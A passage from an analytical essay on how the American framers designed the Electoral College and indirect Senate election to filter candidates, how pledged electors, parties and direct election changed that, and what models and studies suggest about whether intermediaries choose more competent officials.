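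The two votes came from a proposal on 25 July, when Williamson suggested that each citizen vote for three men. Morris reduced the number to two and required one to be from another state. Madison saw that this could favour a candidate with broad support, since the man most states ranked second might well come first overall.

Having the electors meet separately in each state made conspiracy harder but also limited discussion. Delaware's meeting would have had only three electors. Richard Dobbs Spaight of North Carolina moved that all the electors meet at the seat of government, but no other state supported him.

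In the committee's version, the Senate would have chosen the president whenever the electors failed to agree. Wilson called this dangerous because the Senate would also approve the president's appointments and try his impeachment. He added that senators could advise their states to vote for improbable candidates, scattering the votes so that the Senate would make the choice. Sherman proposed that the House choose instead, voting by states. Teaching American History's *Thursday, September 6* records that the change passed by ten states to one.

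#### An election under the original rules

If all thirteen states had taken part in the first election, they would have had 91 electors, one for each of the 65 representatives and 26 senators. Each elector had two votes, so together they would have cast 182, and a candidate would have needed votes from 46 of the 91 electors for a majority. In Teaching American History's *Wednesday, September 5*, Morris uses the same arithmetic to argue that a majority would be easy to reach, because it required little more than a quarter of the votes cast.

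Suppose there are six candidates, and one of them, F, is an orator whom Virginians adore but nobody else knows. All 12 of Virginia's electors vote for him, but each must give his other vote to someone from another state.

| Candidate | Votes if the electors mostly agree | Votes if they scatter |
|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 42 |
| B | 40 | 40 |
| C | 30 | 36 |
| D | 24 | 30 |
| E | 18 | 22 |
| F | 12 | 12 |

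If the electors mostly agree, A becomes president with 58 votes. B becomes vice president as the runner-up, although fewer than half of the electors named him. The largest state's favourite comes last.

If the votes scatter, no candidate gets the 46 needed to win, and the House chooses among the top five. That rules out F but not E, even though three-quarters of the electors left E off their ballots. E needs the votes of seven state delegations. The seven smallest delegations in the first House had only 22 of the 65 seats, and 15 members were enough for a majority in all seven, so those 15 could have made E president. A, the electors' favourite, would then have become vice president, because that office went to the remaining candidate with the most electoral votes.

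Several delegates expected the votes to scatter nearly every time, and Mason thought the electors would fail to produce a majority "nineteen times in twenty". This did not trouble Sherman, since the large states would in effect nominate the candidates and the small states would choose among them. Wilson and Abraham Baldwin of Georgia thought the problem would fade as men became known throughout the country. If Mason was right, the electors would usually only nominate candidates, and the quality of the president would depend mostly on the House.

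### "A moral certainty"

Jay wrote in *The Federalist 64* that the electors and the state legislatures would generally consist of the most enlightened and respectable citizens, who would vote only for men known for ability and virtue. *The Federalist 68*, published a week later and probably written by Hamilton, went further. It said the process gave "a moral certainty", meaning a practical one, that every president would be eminently qualified.

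Publius argued that a few men chosen by their fellow citizens to elect the president would be likely to have the information and discernment they needed. Choosing several electors would excite the country less than choosing one ruler, and electors who met in separate states would be less likely to pass their excitement on to the people. They would also serve too briefly for anyone to corrupt so many scattered men. "The little arts of popularity" might win a man the highest office in one state, but he would need a different kind of merit to gain the confidence of the whole Union.

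The last argument is the most important for keeping out demagogues, and it hardly depends on the electors. It is Madison's claim about large districts applied to the whole country, and Morris had used it in July to argue for popular election. Smith's objection that a large electorate favors famous candidates applies here too, since a victorious general could be known and loved in all thirteen states without being able to govern.

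The claim about discernment depends on the electors, and Pinckney had already attacked it in the convention. He said the electors would be "strangers to the several candidates" and so unable to compare their merits. An elector in Georgia would probably know no more about a candidate from New Hampshire than an educated neighbour did. He might weigh the available reports more carefully, but nothing in the rules provided for better ones.

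Publius also wrote that the people of each state would choose the electors, but the Constitution left the method to the state legislatures. He assumed that the electors would be free to use their judgment, but the Constitution did not stop them from pledging their votes beforehand, as they soon did.

Hamilton had sounded much less certain six months earlier. On 6 September he told the convention that he disliked the scheme of government in general and would support it as "better than nothing". He preferred electors to a choice by Congress, but he agreed with those who expected the electors' votes to scatter, leaving the Senate to decide. The convention gave the final choice to the House later that day, which met part of his objection. The electors were still no more likely to agree, so his later "moral certainty" would often have depended on the House's choice. When he expressed that certainty,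 he was campaigning for ratification in New York, and he noted that the mode of electing the president was almost the only important part of the Constitution to have escaped severe criticism.

### If the choice goes wrong

The delegates also provided a way to remove an unfit president. On 2 June Mason said that this was necessary because of "the fallibility of those who choose", as well as the corruptibility of the man they chose. The convention settled on impeachment, in which the House brings charges and the Senate tries them.

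Pinckney and Morris tried to remove impeachment from the plan on 20 July. Teaching American History's *Friday, July 20* records the debate. Rufus King of Massachusetts argued that a president with a fixed term would face a sufficient trial at the next election. Mason asked whether a man who had bought his electors should escape punishment by buying them again. Madison thought the end of a term might come too late. He said a legislature could survive a few corrupt or failing members, but the incapacity or treachery of a single executive might be fatal to the republic. Morris changed his mind during the debate, recalling that Louis XIV of France had bribed Charles II of England. The delegates kept impeachment by eight states to two.

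Franklin defended impeachment as a protection for the president. He said people had turned to assassination where no regular procedure existed, which deprived a ruler of both his life and the chance to clear his name. Athenian ostracism was far milder but also gave its target no chance to answer.

| | Ostracism | Impeachment |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | None | Treason, bribery, or other high crimes and misdemeanors |
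| Defence | No speeches | A trial before senators on oath |
| Decision | A plurality of those who voted | Two-thirds of the senators present |
| Penalty | Ten years' exile | Removal, and possibly a ban on holding office again |

In the first Senate, with all 26 members present, nine could have saved a president whom the other seventeen wanted to convict. Impeachment therefore protects an innocent man much better than ostracism did, though it also protects a dangerous man with enough friends in the Senate. It also applies only to what a president has already done, whereas the Athenians could exile a man for what they feared he might do.

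The convention came close to allowing something like ostracism on 8 September, when it considered the grounds for removing the president. The draft mentioned only treason and bribery. Mason objected that these would not cover attempts to subvert the Constitution. He thought this gap mattered more because the Constitution forbade bills of attainder, by which a legislature punishes a named person without a trial. He proposed adding "maladministration", according to Teaching American History's *CC Day 82*. Madison replied that such a vague word would let the Senate keep or dismiss the president as it pleased, and Mason substituted "high crimes and misdemeanors".

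In July, Madison had wanted protection against a president's incapacity and negligence, but "high crimes and misdemeanors," the phrase he helped bring about in September, does not clearly cover either. Gunning Bedford of Delaware had raised this problem on 1 June, when he argued against a seven-year term because impeachment would reach a president's misconduct but not his incapacity. A persuasive man who governed badly within the law would be safe until the next election. The convention at least shortened the president's term to four years.

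### Why electors?

The delegates had to decide whether the people should elect the president directly and, if not, whether Congress or electors should choose him. Several of the arguments against a popular vote were not arguments for choosing electors over Congress.

Fear of demagogues mattered mainly in the first decision. Pinckney and Gerry both cited it against popular election. Gerry said that the people's ignorance would let an organised group delude them, and gave as his example the Society of the Cincinnati, an association of former army officers that he called respectable but too influential. Yet on 17 July Pinckney wanted Congress to choose, and in September he was still attacking electors. Wilson, Morris and Madison, the delegates who did most to move the choice out of Congress, thought well of popular election. King's notes of 31 May, in *Notes of Rufus King in the Federal Convention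 of 1787*, record Madison as saying that if the people voted in large districts there would be "no danger of Demagogues". Madison was speaking of the House, and the remark is missing from his own record of the speech, but it is consistent with his arguments elsewhere.

A more common objection to a popular vote was that voters would be poorly informed. Mason, Sherman and Gerry all raised it, and even Williamson, who granted that some men were then known to almost everyone, doubted that this would last. The objection does not fully justify using electors, since Pinckney argued that they would be poorly informed too.

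Slavery also counted against a popular vote. On 17 July Williamson observed that Virginia, though the largest state, would not control such an election, because "her slaves will have no suffrage". Two days later Madison called this difficulty serious and said electors avoided it. Electors did so because the Constitution counted three-fifths of the enslaved population when it distributed House seats, and a state's number of electors depended on its number of seats. In the 1790 census Virginia and Pennsylvania had roughly equal free populations, but under the apportionment that followed, Virginia had 21 electors and Pennsylvania 15.

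This advantage was real, but the votes at the convention do not suggest that the slave states adopted electors to gain it. North Carolina, South Carolina and Georgia voted against electors on 19 July, and the Carolinas did so again in September. Choice by Congress would have given them a similar advantage, since the three-fifths rule already applied to the House. Slavery therefore helps explain why the convention rejected a popular vote and how it distributed the electors, but not why it preferred electors to a choice by Congress.

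The interests of small states explain why electors had to cast one of their two votes for someone from another state, and why each state had one vote when the House chose the president. Small states also benefited from the two electors that each state received for its senators. The National Park Service describes the final plan as a settlement between large and small states that also protected the president's independence from Congress.

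That independence is the best-supported reason for choosing electors over Congress. When Randolph and Pinckney asked on 4 September why the committee had changed the method, Morris gave six reasons. He began with the danger of intrigue if Congress appointed the president and ended with the "indispensable necessity" of making the executive independent of it. The others included the awkwardness of banning a second term, the difficulty of finding a court to try a president whom Congress had appointed, and the wish of many delegates for a direct popular vote. Sherman, who had wanted a dependent president in June, also said the change was meant to remove the ban on a second term and free the president from Congress, and neither man mentioned demagogues.

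Nobody is known to have kept notes of the committee's discussions, so its members may have had unstated motives. But Morris and Sherman were answering colleagues who had heard the same debates, two days before the decisive vote. *The Federalist 68*, which says much more about popularity and fitness, came six months later and was addressed to the voters of New York.

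## What became of the electors and the indirectly elected Senate

George Washington received a vote from every elector in the first two presidential elections, so the electors had no difficult choice to make until he retired. By 1796 two parties had formed, and most electors had promised their votes in advance. State legislatures kept a real choice of senators for much longer, but the largest party in the legislature usually made that choice.

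### Electors who promised not to think

In 1796 the Federalists supported John Adams and the Democratic-Republicans supported Thomas Jefferson. According to the Supreme Court's *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020), candidates for elector declared their choice beforehand, and all but one of those elected voted as expected. The exception was Samuel Miles of Pennsylvania, a Federalist who voted for Jefferson. A voter complained in a newspaper that he had chosen Miles "to act, not to think".

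Miles could defend breaking faith with his party because he had followed the voters. Jefferson's electors had narrowly won the state's popular vote, and Miles owed his place to Federalist trickery. On this account, neither Miles nor his critic thought that an elector should decide for himself which man was fitter to be president.

Voters had good reason to prefer electors who would not deliberate. Suppose a voter wants Jefferson and must choose between a candidate for elector who promises to vote for Jefferson and a wiser one who promises only to weigh the merits of everyone available. If the voter thinks the wiser man has a 30 percent chance of voting for someone else, he would accept that risk only if he trusted the man's judgment more than his own, and few people who have already picked a president would trust an elector that much.

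Pledges also spread from one party to the other. If 40 of 91 electors pledge themselves to one candidate and the other 51 stay uncommitted, he needs only six of the 51 for a majority, while any rival needs 46 of them. Voters who dislike him will soon want pledged electors of their own.

The framers had made no rule against such pledges, though they knew of one possible safeguard in the oath Maryland required of the electors who chose its state senate. Those electors swore to elect the men they believed, in their "judgment and conscience," to be best qualified. A similar oath for presidential electors would probably have changed little, because Federalist voters would have picked electors who could sincerely swear that Adams was the best man.

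### The Twelfth Amendment

The original rules gave each elector two votes for president, which worked badly once the electors voted by party. In 1796 Adams won with 71 votes, and Jefferson, his opponent, became vice president with 68. In 1800 every elector who voted for Jefferson also voted for Aaron Burr, whom the Republicans wanted as vice president, so the two men tied. The House of Representatives took 36 ballots to elect Jefferson. Hamilton loathed Jefferson but thought Burr more dangerous, so he lobbied the Federalists in the House to let Jefferson win.

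Hamilton was comparing the candidates' fitness for office, roughly as he and Jay had expected electors to do. But he and the House Federalists could do this largely because their own candidate had already lost.

The Twelfth Amendment, ratified in 1804, had electors cast separate votes for president and vice president. If nobody had a majority for president, the House would choose among the top three candidates instead of the top five. Running mates could no longer tie for president, so electors could safely vote for both of their party's candidates. In 1833 Justice Joseph Story wrote that the public would consider an elector's use of his own judgment "a political usurpation" and a fraud on his constituents.

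The House has chosen a president under the Twelfth Amendment only once, after the election of 1824. Andrew Jackson, a popular general, led with 99 electoral votes but needed 131. Henry Clay, the Speaker of the House, doubted that winning a battle qualified anyone for the presidency, and helped to elect John Quincy Adams, the runner-up. Adams then made Clay secretary of state. Jackson's supporters called this a corrupt bargain and campaigned on it for four years. Jackson won easily in 1828, so the House's choice had delayed his presidency by one term.

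### Ninety broken pledges

FairVote's *Faithless electors* counts 90 electors who departed from their party's nominee for president, out of 23,507 electoral votes in 58 elections.

| Election | Electors | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1796 | 1 | Miles voted for Jefferson |
| 1808 | 6 | Republicans refused to support James Madison |
| 1820 | 1 | A New Hampshire elector denied James Monroe a unanimous vote |
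| 1872 | 63 | Horace Greeley, who had lost the election, died before the electors met |
| 1948–2004 | 9 | One elector in each of nine elections |
| 2016 | 10 | Three of the votes did not count, because of state rules |

Without Greeley's electors, the total is 27, or about one vote in 870. None of these votes changed the result of an election.

Most modern faithless electors could not have changed the outcome of an election. Excess of Democracy (2019), a blog on election law, finds that since 1900 electors for losing candidates have cast 11 faithless votes for president, while electors for winners have cast only five. An elector whose candidate has lost can protest without affecting the result. Lloyd Bailey, a Republican elector who deserted Richard Nixon in 1968, later admitted that he would have voted for Nixon if his vote could have changed the outcome.

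The few electors who used their own judgment give little reason to wish that more had. Bailey voted for George Wallace, a segregationist. In 1836, 23 Virginia electors refused to support Richard Johnson, their party's candidate for vice president, because he had lived with an enslaved woman as his wife. This denied him a majority, so the Senate had to elect him. In 1960 an Oklahoma Republican named Henry Irwin telegraphed the other 218 Republican electors to propose a conservative senator in place of both nominees. About 40 replied, but nobody else in his party switched.

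### The attempt of 2016

In 2016 a few electors tried to do what *The Federalist 68* had described. Donald Trump had won states with 306 electoral votes and needed 270. Three Democratic electors in Washington State voted for Colin Powell, a Republican former secretary of state, instead of Hillary Clinton. They hoped Republican electors would also abandon their nominee and send the election to the House.

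The plan needed 37 Republican electors to defect, but only two did, both in Texas. One voted for John Kasich and the other for Ron Paul. Even with 37 defections, the plan would probably have failed, because the House would have voted with one vote per state, and Republicans controlled most of the state delegations.

Washington fined three of its electors $1,000 each, and they appealed to the Supreme Court. They argued that words such as "elector" and "vote" imply a free choice, and that Hamilton and Jay had expected electors to use discretion. The Court upheld the fines in *Chiafalo v. Washington*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a state's power to appoint electors includes the power to set conditions, and that nothing in the Constitution protects an elector's discretion, whatever the framers expected. She also relied on more than two centuries of practice, in which electors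 had been "trusty transmitters of other people's decisions". Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but thought the power belonged to the states because the Constitution does not mention it.

The decision allows states to bind their electors but does not require them to. FairVote counts 38 pledge laws, including one in Washington, D.C. Some states fine an elector who breaks the pledge, while others cancel the vote and replace the elector. A commission drafted a model law that cancels the vote and, as of 2026, had counted 18 enactments of it or similar laws, according to Electoral Vote Map's *What Are Faithless Electors?* No elector broke a pledge in 2020 or 2024.

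Electoral votes still decide who becomes president, although the electors' judgment plays no part. The law professor Michael Dorf notes in *Hamilton Versus Trump Part 4* that Clinton received about three million more votes than Trump in 2016. Hamilton had defended the Electoral College as a barrier to mere popularity, but the electors chose the less popular candidate without considering whether he was fit.

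### How legislatures chose senators

Voters had less reason to demand pledges from state legislators, who had laws to pass as well as senators to elect. The best-known exception came in Illinois in 1858, when both parties named their Senate candidates before the legislative election. Abraham Lincoln, the Republican, and Stephen Douglas, the Democrat, debated across the state. Neither man's name was on the ballot, but voters in effect chose between them by voting for their parties' legislative candidates. The new legislature re-elected Douglas.

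The political scientist William Riker argued that voters often had a say of this kind. Karol (2015), reviewing a book by Wendy Schiller and Charles Stewart, thinks it shows that 1858 was an anomaly. Party conventions almost never nominated Senate candidates, and a sitting senator could not be sure of re-election even when his own party controlled the legislature. In Karol's words, voters were writing "blank checks to the party of their choice".

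*The 100th Anniversary of the 17th Amendment* (Schiller and Stewart 2013) draws on votes from 752 Senate elections in state legislatures between 1871 and 1913. The party with a majority in the legislature won 98 percent of them. Its legislators usually chose a candidate in a caucus, a party meeting that could be private or public, and anyone who took part was expected to support the winner. The formal vote was then often as predictable as that of the presidential electors.

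Legislators therefore kept some judgment of their own, but they used it in the caucus and almost always to choose among men from their own party. They mostly chose experienced politicians. About 65 percent of first-time winners came straight from another elected office, and in more than 80 percent of all elections the winner had held one at some point.

Turnover in the legislatures also made it harder for them to supervise the senators they had elected. More than two-thirds of legislators served only one term, usually of two years, so most of those who had elected a senator were gone before his six years were up. Karol concludes that senators who wanted another term had to please the party organisations and business interests, which remained in place.

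### Deadlock and bribery

When a caucus failed to unite its party, the legislature could deadlock. A federal law of 1866 required the two houses to meet together and vote at least once a day until somebody won a majority or the session ended. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Seventeenth Amendment* (2006) counts 71 deadlocks between 1885 and 1912, 17 of which left a seat empty for at least a whole legislative session. Delaware had no senators at all from 1901 to 1903.

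Karol's explanation is more convincing than the Center's. He points to small parties that held the balance of power and to losing factions that refused to accept the caucus's choice. The Center blames legislatures in which different parties controlled the two houses, but one party would usually have a majority once the houses met together.

Deadlocks gave rich candidates an opportunity to buy votes. Unlike a briber in Venice, a candidate knew from the start whose votes he needed, and he could try again every day. William Clark, a Montana mine owner, admitted to spending more than $140,000 on his election in 1899. A Senate committee found that he had bought eight of the votes in his majority of fifteen, and he resigned before the Senate could expel him. The Montana legislature elected him again in 1901. William Lorimer's election in Illinois also ended a long deadlock. A newspaper later reported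 that four legislators had taken bribes to vote for him, and the Senate unseated him in 1912.

It is hard to know how common this was. Investigators proved corruption in only seven of 1,180 elections between 1789 and 1909, according to the Center, whereas Schiller and Stewart call large spending, including bribery, typical of the system. These claims are compatible because both parties to a bribe want to hide it. Schiller and Stewart's estimate of the usual cost of a seat, about $12.6 million in 2012 dollars, is probably much too high, since it averages only three contests, two of which were notorious for their expense.

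### The legislatures give up their choice

Oregon held a popular election for senators without amending the Constitution. Candidates for the legislature could promise to vote for whichever Senate candidate won a statewide popular vote. In 1908 the voters preferred George Chamberlain, a Democrat, and the mostly Republican legislature elected him. Oregon's legislators had come to pledge their votes as presidential electors did, and for the same reason. A voter who cared about the Senate would prefer a legislator who had made the promise. Within five years most states had some form of popular vote for senators, according to the Heritage Foundation.

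The Seventeenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, required every state to elect its senators directly. To ratify it, state legislatures had to give up their own power to choose senators. In 52 of the 72 chambers that voted for ratification, nobody voted against it. This is strong evidence that few legislators still valued that power, though many had already lost it to primaries.

Some modern conservatives argue that the Seventeenth Amendment removed the states' protection against the federal government. Providing that protection was one purpose of having state legislatures choose senators, but Karol doubts that senators were still doing so when the amendment was adopted. Legislatures could not recall senators, and the early practice of instructing them had faded by the mid-nineteenth century. After that, senators voted mainly with their parties.

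### Did direct election produce different senators?

If legislatures had been good judges of competence, senators should have become less qualified after 1913. The easiest qualification to count is experience in office, which did not fall, though it is only a rough sign of competence because experienced officials can still do their jobs badly. Crook and Hibbing (1997), in *A Not-so-distant Mirror*, compared the Senate before and after the change, using the House to control for other changes in the period. They found that the Senate's membership had changed, and later summaries of their work report that senators became more likely to have served in government before. Schiller and Stewart found that nearly 88 percent of the senators in the Congress of 2007–2009 had held elected office.

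Family connections are another rough sign of how legislators are chosen. *Political Dynasties* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Snyder, 2007) found that members of Congress whose relatives had served before them were less common where parties competed closely, perhaps because a party sure of winning is freer to favour its friends. These members were also less likely to have held public office before. The Center for the Study of Federalism reports that senators have had fewer family ties to Congress since direct election began. But Dal Bó and colleagues found that such ties have become rarer in Congress generally, and they remain more common in the Senate than in the House, so direct election may explain little of the decline.

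In *Agency Problems and Electoral Institutions* (2006), the political scientists Sean Gailmard and Jeffery Jenkins asked instead how well voters and legislatures controlled the senators they chose. They scored each senator's voting record from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and compared the scores with each state's vote for the Democratic candidate in presidential elections from 1872 to 2004.

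- **Closer to the voters.** Before 1913, a state that leaned slightly to one side often sent senators as extreme as those from a strongly partisan state. Afterwards, such states tended to have more moderate senators.
- **Less closely watched.** The gap between senators from the same state grew by roughly a quarter, allowing for the state's politics. Gailmard and Jenkins take this to mean that senators had more freedom to follow their own aims.

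In *Agency Problems, the 17th Amendment, and Representation in the Senate*, Gailmard and Jenkins (2009) argue that state legislators understood politics better than voters did and held senators to a stricter standard, but that the standard was the legislators' own. They compare the old system to "a reliable shot that misses the bull's eye". They found no shift like the Senate's in the House, whose elections had not changed, which makes it more likely that the amendment was the cause.

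Looser supervision could help a demagogue, because a senator whose voters know little about his work can keep his seat by making speeches. Broadstreet's *The Direct Election of Senators and the Emergence of the Modern Presidency* suggests that state legislators knew more than most voters about foreign policy, and that once senators had to please voters directly, they paid more attention to local concerns and were less able to restrain presidents abroad. If so, the old Senate was a better check on a president, even though its members were no more experienced.

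### Parties as gatekeepers

Political parties had meanwhile become a filter that the framers had not planned. In the early nineteenth century, each party's members of Congress met in a caucus to choose the candidate its electors would support. From the 1830s, state delegates made the choice at national conventions, where state and local politicians controlled most of the votes. Some states introduced primaries in the early twentieth century, but the results seldom bound the delegates.

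In 1968 the Democrats nominated Hubert Humphrey, who had not competed in the primaries, while police and protesters fought in the streets outside the convention. After he lost, the party set up a commission to reform its rules. From 1972 both parties chose most of their delegates through primaries and local party meetings whose results largely determined the nominee.

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue in The New Republic that the old system protected American democracy. Extremists such as Huey Long, Joseph McCarthy and George Wallace attracted large followings, but none could win a major party's nomination without the support of its politicians. For decades after 1972, candidates still needed allies among donors, newspaper editors and state officials, whose support amounted to an "invisible primary". In 2016 Trump won the Republican nomination without most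 of those allies, helped by his celebrity and as much as $2 billion in free media coverage. Dorf similarly argues that parties did the filtering that electors never did, until primaries weakened the parties.

#### How good is the evidence?

The three politicians are weaker evidence than they seem. An assassin killed Long in 1935, before he could run for president, and McCarthy never sought the office. Wallace did run and won several Democratic primaries in 1972, under the new rules, but a gunman badly wounded him during the campaign. Levitsky and Ziblatt reply in effect that most dangerous outsiders never ran because they knew they would fail. That is plausible, but the lack of such candidates could also mean that few of these men wanted the job.

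A good speech could also sway party politicians. In 1896 William Jennings Bryan, a 36-year-old former congressman, won the Democratic nomination after his speech against the gold standard sent the convention into an uproar. The delegates behaved much like the crowd that a convention was supposed to replace, and Bryan's opponents called him a demagogue. He did not threaten the Constitution, so he is not quite a counterexample to Levitsky and Ziblatt, who are mainly concerned with would-be authoritarians.

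#### Whom else did they keep out?

Levitsky and Ziblatt concede that the convention system largely excluded the poor, women and minorities. It could also stop a reformer as easily as a demagogue. In 1912 Theodore Roosevelt won most of the Republican primaries, but the convention renominated President William Howard Taft. Because Taft's supporters controlled the party machinery, the delegates did not have to decide whether Roosevelt was a reformer robbed by party bosses, as his admirers believed, or an ambitious man who wanted a third term, as his critics did.

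Until 1936 the Democrats required a nominee to win two-thirds of the delegates, which gave white Southern politicians a near-veto. A candidate who threatened segregation would have struggled to win the nomination. The rule thus protected a system that denied most Black Southerners the vote, and any judgment of how well it defended democracy depends on whether they are counted.

#### Superdelegates

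In the early 1980s the Democrats gave some of this power back by making members of Congress, governors and other party figures delegates who did not have to commit to a candidate. These "superdelegates" made up about 15 percent of the convention in 2016. Most of them favoured Clinton, which angered supporters of her rival Bernie Sanders, although Dorf points out that she would have won without them. In 2018 the party barred superdelegates from voting on the first ballot unless the result was already certain.

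Dorf thinks superdelegates were meant to favour centrists who could win a general election. That purpose may conflict with screening for competence, since a party that wants to win has reason to prefer a persuasive candidate to an able one. But party politicians have worked with many of the candidates and may have to govern with the winner. Brookings' *Voters need help* argues on these grounds for giving them a larger role alongside primaries. It values primaries as tests of a candidate's ability to excite voters and raise money.

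Party leaders can still act when they agree. In July 2024 President Joe Biden, who had won nearly all the Democratic primaries, withdrew after many leading Democrats lost confidence in his ability to campaign and serve another term. The delegates nominated Vice President Kamala Harris, who had not run in the primaries.

Giving Republican officials the same influence would probably not have stopped Trump that year. His supporters had won many of the party's offices since 2016, and his daughter-in-law had become co-chair of its national committee. His supporters, like the voters of 1796, had chosen intermediaries who already agreed with them.

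## Whether intermediaries choose more competent people

A small body will choose more competent people than the public would only if its members meet several conditions. Party officials, for example, usually know a candidate better than voters do, but those who owe their posts to his supporters are unlikely to use that knowledge against him.

- **Better information.** They know more than the public about who can do the job.
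- **A wish to use it.** They prefer the abler candidate to one who is more loyal to them or more likely to win.
- **Independence.** The candidate has no hold over them, and they do not simply copy one another.
- **Answerability.** Somebody can make them pay for a bad choice.

Independence and accountability conflict, because anyone who can punish an intermediary for a bad choice can also punish him for an unwelcome one. An unpledged presidential elector is accountable to nobody, since he serves for one day and goes home. Electors who were pledged to parties became so accountable to them that they stopped using their own judgment.

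### Competence and persuasiveness in a simple model

Suppose each candidate has a level of competence, *C*, and a level of persuasiveness, *P*. The two traits are independent of each other, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a candidate with a competence of 1 is more competent than about 84 percent of candidates. The choosers pick the candidate with the highest *C* + *wP*, where *w* is the weight they give to persuasiveness. This weight is 0 for a perfect judge of competence and 2 for a crowd that cares twice as much about persuasiveness as about competence.

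The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + *w*²). On average, the best of ten candidates scores 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred scores 2.51. If the winner scores *m* standard deviations above the mean on average, his average competence is *m*/√(1 + *w*²), and his average persuasiveness is *w* times that.

| Candidates | Weight on persuasiveness (*w*) | Winner's average competence | Winner's average persuasiveness |
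|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.54 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.69 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.12 | 2.24 |

A crowd with a *w* of 2 does better than a lottery, which would produce an average competence of 0. But with ten candidates, the crowd elects someone of below-average competence about 23 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for choosers with a *w* of 1. Letting people half as susceptible to a good speaker choose improves the winner's competence about as much as finding ten times as many candidates.

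Madison's larger pool therefore helps even voters who judge badly, as long as they give competence some weight. It also makes the winner more persuasive. When a crowd with a *w* of 2 has a hundred candidates instead of ten, the winner's competence rises by 0.43 and his persuasiveness by 0.87. Being more persuasive helps an able and loyal leader govern, but it makes a disloyal one more dangerous.

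These results change if persuasive candidates tend to be less competent, as Aristotle's remarks on flatterers suggest. If the correlation between the two traits is *ρ*, the winner's average competence becomes *m*(1 + *wρ*)/√(1 + *w*² + 2*wρ*). With a *w* of 2 and a correlation of −0.5, this is 0, so the crowd does no better than a lottery. If the correlation is more negative, the winner tends to be less competent than the average candidate, and a larger pool widens the gap.

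Intermediaries may favor candidates who are loyal to them, a weakness the crowd lacks. Suppose they have a *w* of 1 but give loyalty, a third independent trait, a weight of 1.7. With ten candidates, the winner's average competence is then about 0.70, almost the same as the crowd's choice, so favoring loyalty cancels almost all the benefit of resisting oratory. Random errors of the same size in their estimates of competence, caused by ignorance, would lower the result just as much.

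### Eleven electors and ten thousand voters

Intermediaries usually decide as a group, which ought to make their choices more reliable. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about groups that decide by majority between two options, one of which is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), he assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is better than even, and that one member's error doesn't make another's more likely. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

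If eleven electors are each right 60 percent of the time and judge independently, their majority is right about 75 percent of the time. If ten of them copy the eleventh, the majority is right only 60 percent of the time. Even if only four copy a fifth and the other six judge independently, the majority is right only 62 percent of the time.

However, Condorcet's theorem can favour large electorates over small bodies. If 10,001 independent voters are each right 51 percent of the time, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time, far more often than the eleven better-informed electors. Anyone arguing for a filter therefore has to assume either that the typical voter is wrong more often than right or that voters make the same mistakes together, and a demagogue who addresses all of them could cause both.

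People can also make the same mistake without copying one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that voters share evidence and ways of thinking, so whatever misleads one will probably mislead others. Suppose the reports about candidates are accurate in four elections out of five, and each elector is then right 70 percent of the time. In the fifth election the reports are false, and each elector is right only 20 percent of the time. Overall, each elector is right 60 percent of the time, and eleven of them voting by majority are right about 74 percent of the time. Adding more electors could not raise that figure above 80 percent, because it would make the wrong result more likely in the fifth election. The framers made electors meet in separate states, which hindered copying but could not protect them from a false report that reached every state.

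The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer and that everyone is trying to find it. A debtor and a creditor who want different laws may each be voting correctly for their own interests.

### Appointed treasurers and elected regulators

It is hard to measure how much weight real voters and appointers give to persuasiveness, so researchers compare elected officials with appointed ones. The best evidence in favour of appointment comes from California, where some cities elect their treasurer and others appoint one. Elected treasurers must live in the city and usually must have no criminal conviction, while cities can hire appointed treasurers from anywhere and require training in public finance.

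Whalley (2010), in *Elected Versus Appointed Policymakers*, compared what these cities pay to borrow. He looked at local referendums on switching from election to appointment, because cities that appoint their treasurers might also be better run in other ways. Cities where the change narrowly passed should be much like those where it narrowly failed. In this comparison, appointment cut borrowing costs by 20 to 29 percent. Ordinary regressions, which adjust for differences in cities' economies and budgets, gave 17 to 31 percent. The published version, *Elected versus Appointed Policy Makers* (2013), reports a saving of 19 to 31 percent. Chicago Policy Review's *IOU* gives the number of cities as 352.

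Most of the saving came from refinancing old debt when interest rates were favourable, which takes expertise and constant attention. Appointed and elected treasurers sold new debt in much the same way, and those sales were where a treasurer could reward a bank that had given to his campaign. Whalley therefore credits the appointed treasurers' skill and effort more than their freedom from special interests. Managing a modern city's debt evidently takes more than the knowledge everybody has, which Aristotle thought was enough for a treasurer.

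The study cannot show how much of the saving came from choosing better people, because appointment also changes a treasurer's incentives. An appointed treasurer's next job depends on what other finance professionals think of them, while an elected treasurer answers to voters who know little about municipal debt. The same person might therefore work harder if appointed. Whalley warns against applying the result beyond highly technical work. A treasurer's performance is also unusually easy to check, since the city can see what interest it pays.

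Studies of electricity regulators favour election. *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) compared American states that elect their electricity price regulators with states that appoint them. According to Besley, the data covered 40 states from 1960 to 1997, and households in states with elected regulators paid about $60 a year less for electricity, at 1992 prices.

Besley and Coate attribute this to the number of issues voters must settle with a single vote. A governor who appoints regulators runs for office on schools, taxes, crime and many other issues. Few people choose a governor for his views on electricity, so he loses few votes by favouring the power companies, which care about it a great deal. An elected regulator has nothing else to run on, so siding with consumers helps him win. The governor may well know more about the candidates for regulator than voters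 do, but he has less reason to pick the one who would serve voters best.

Low prices are only a rough sign of competence, though, because a regulator who holds prices below the cost of maintaining the network pleases households at first but leaves them with power cuts later. None of the 40 states changed its method of choosing regulators during the period, so the difference in prices may also exist because states already inclined to protect consumers chose to elect their regulators.

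### Judges

American states have chosen the judges of their highest courts by several methods, including partisan elections, nonpartisan elections, and appointment. In *Professionals or Politicians*, Choi, Gulati and Posner (2010) found that appointed judges wrote slightly better opinions, but elected judges wrote many more, which seemed to make up for the difference in quality. They also found that elected judges were no less independent.

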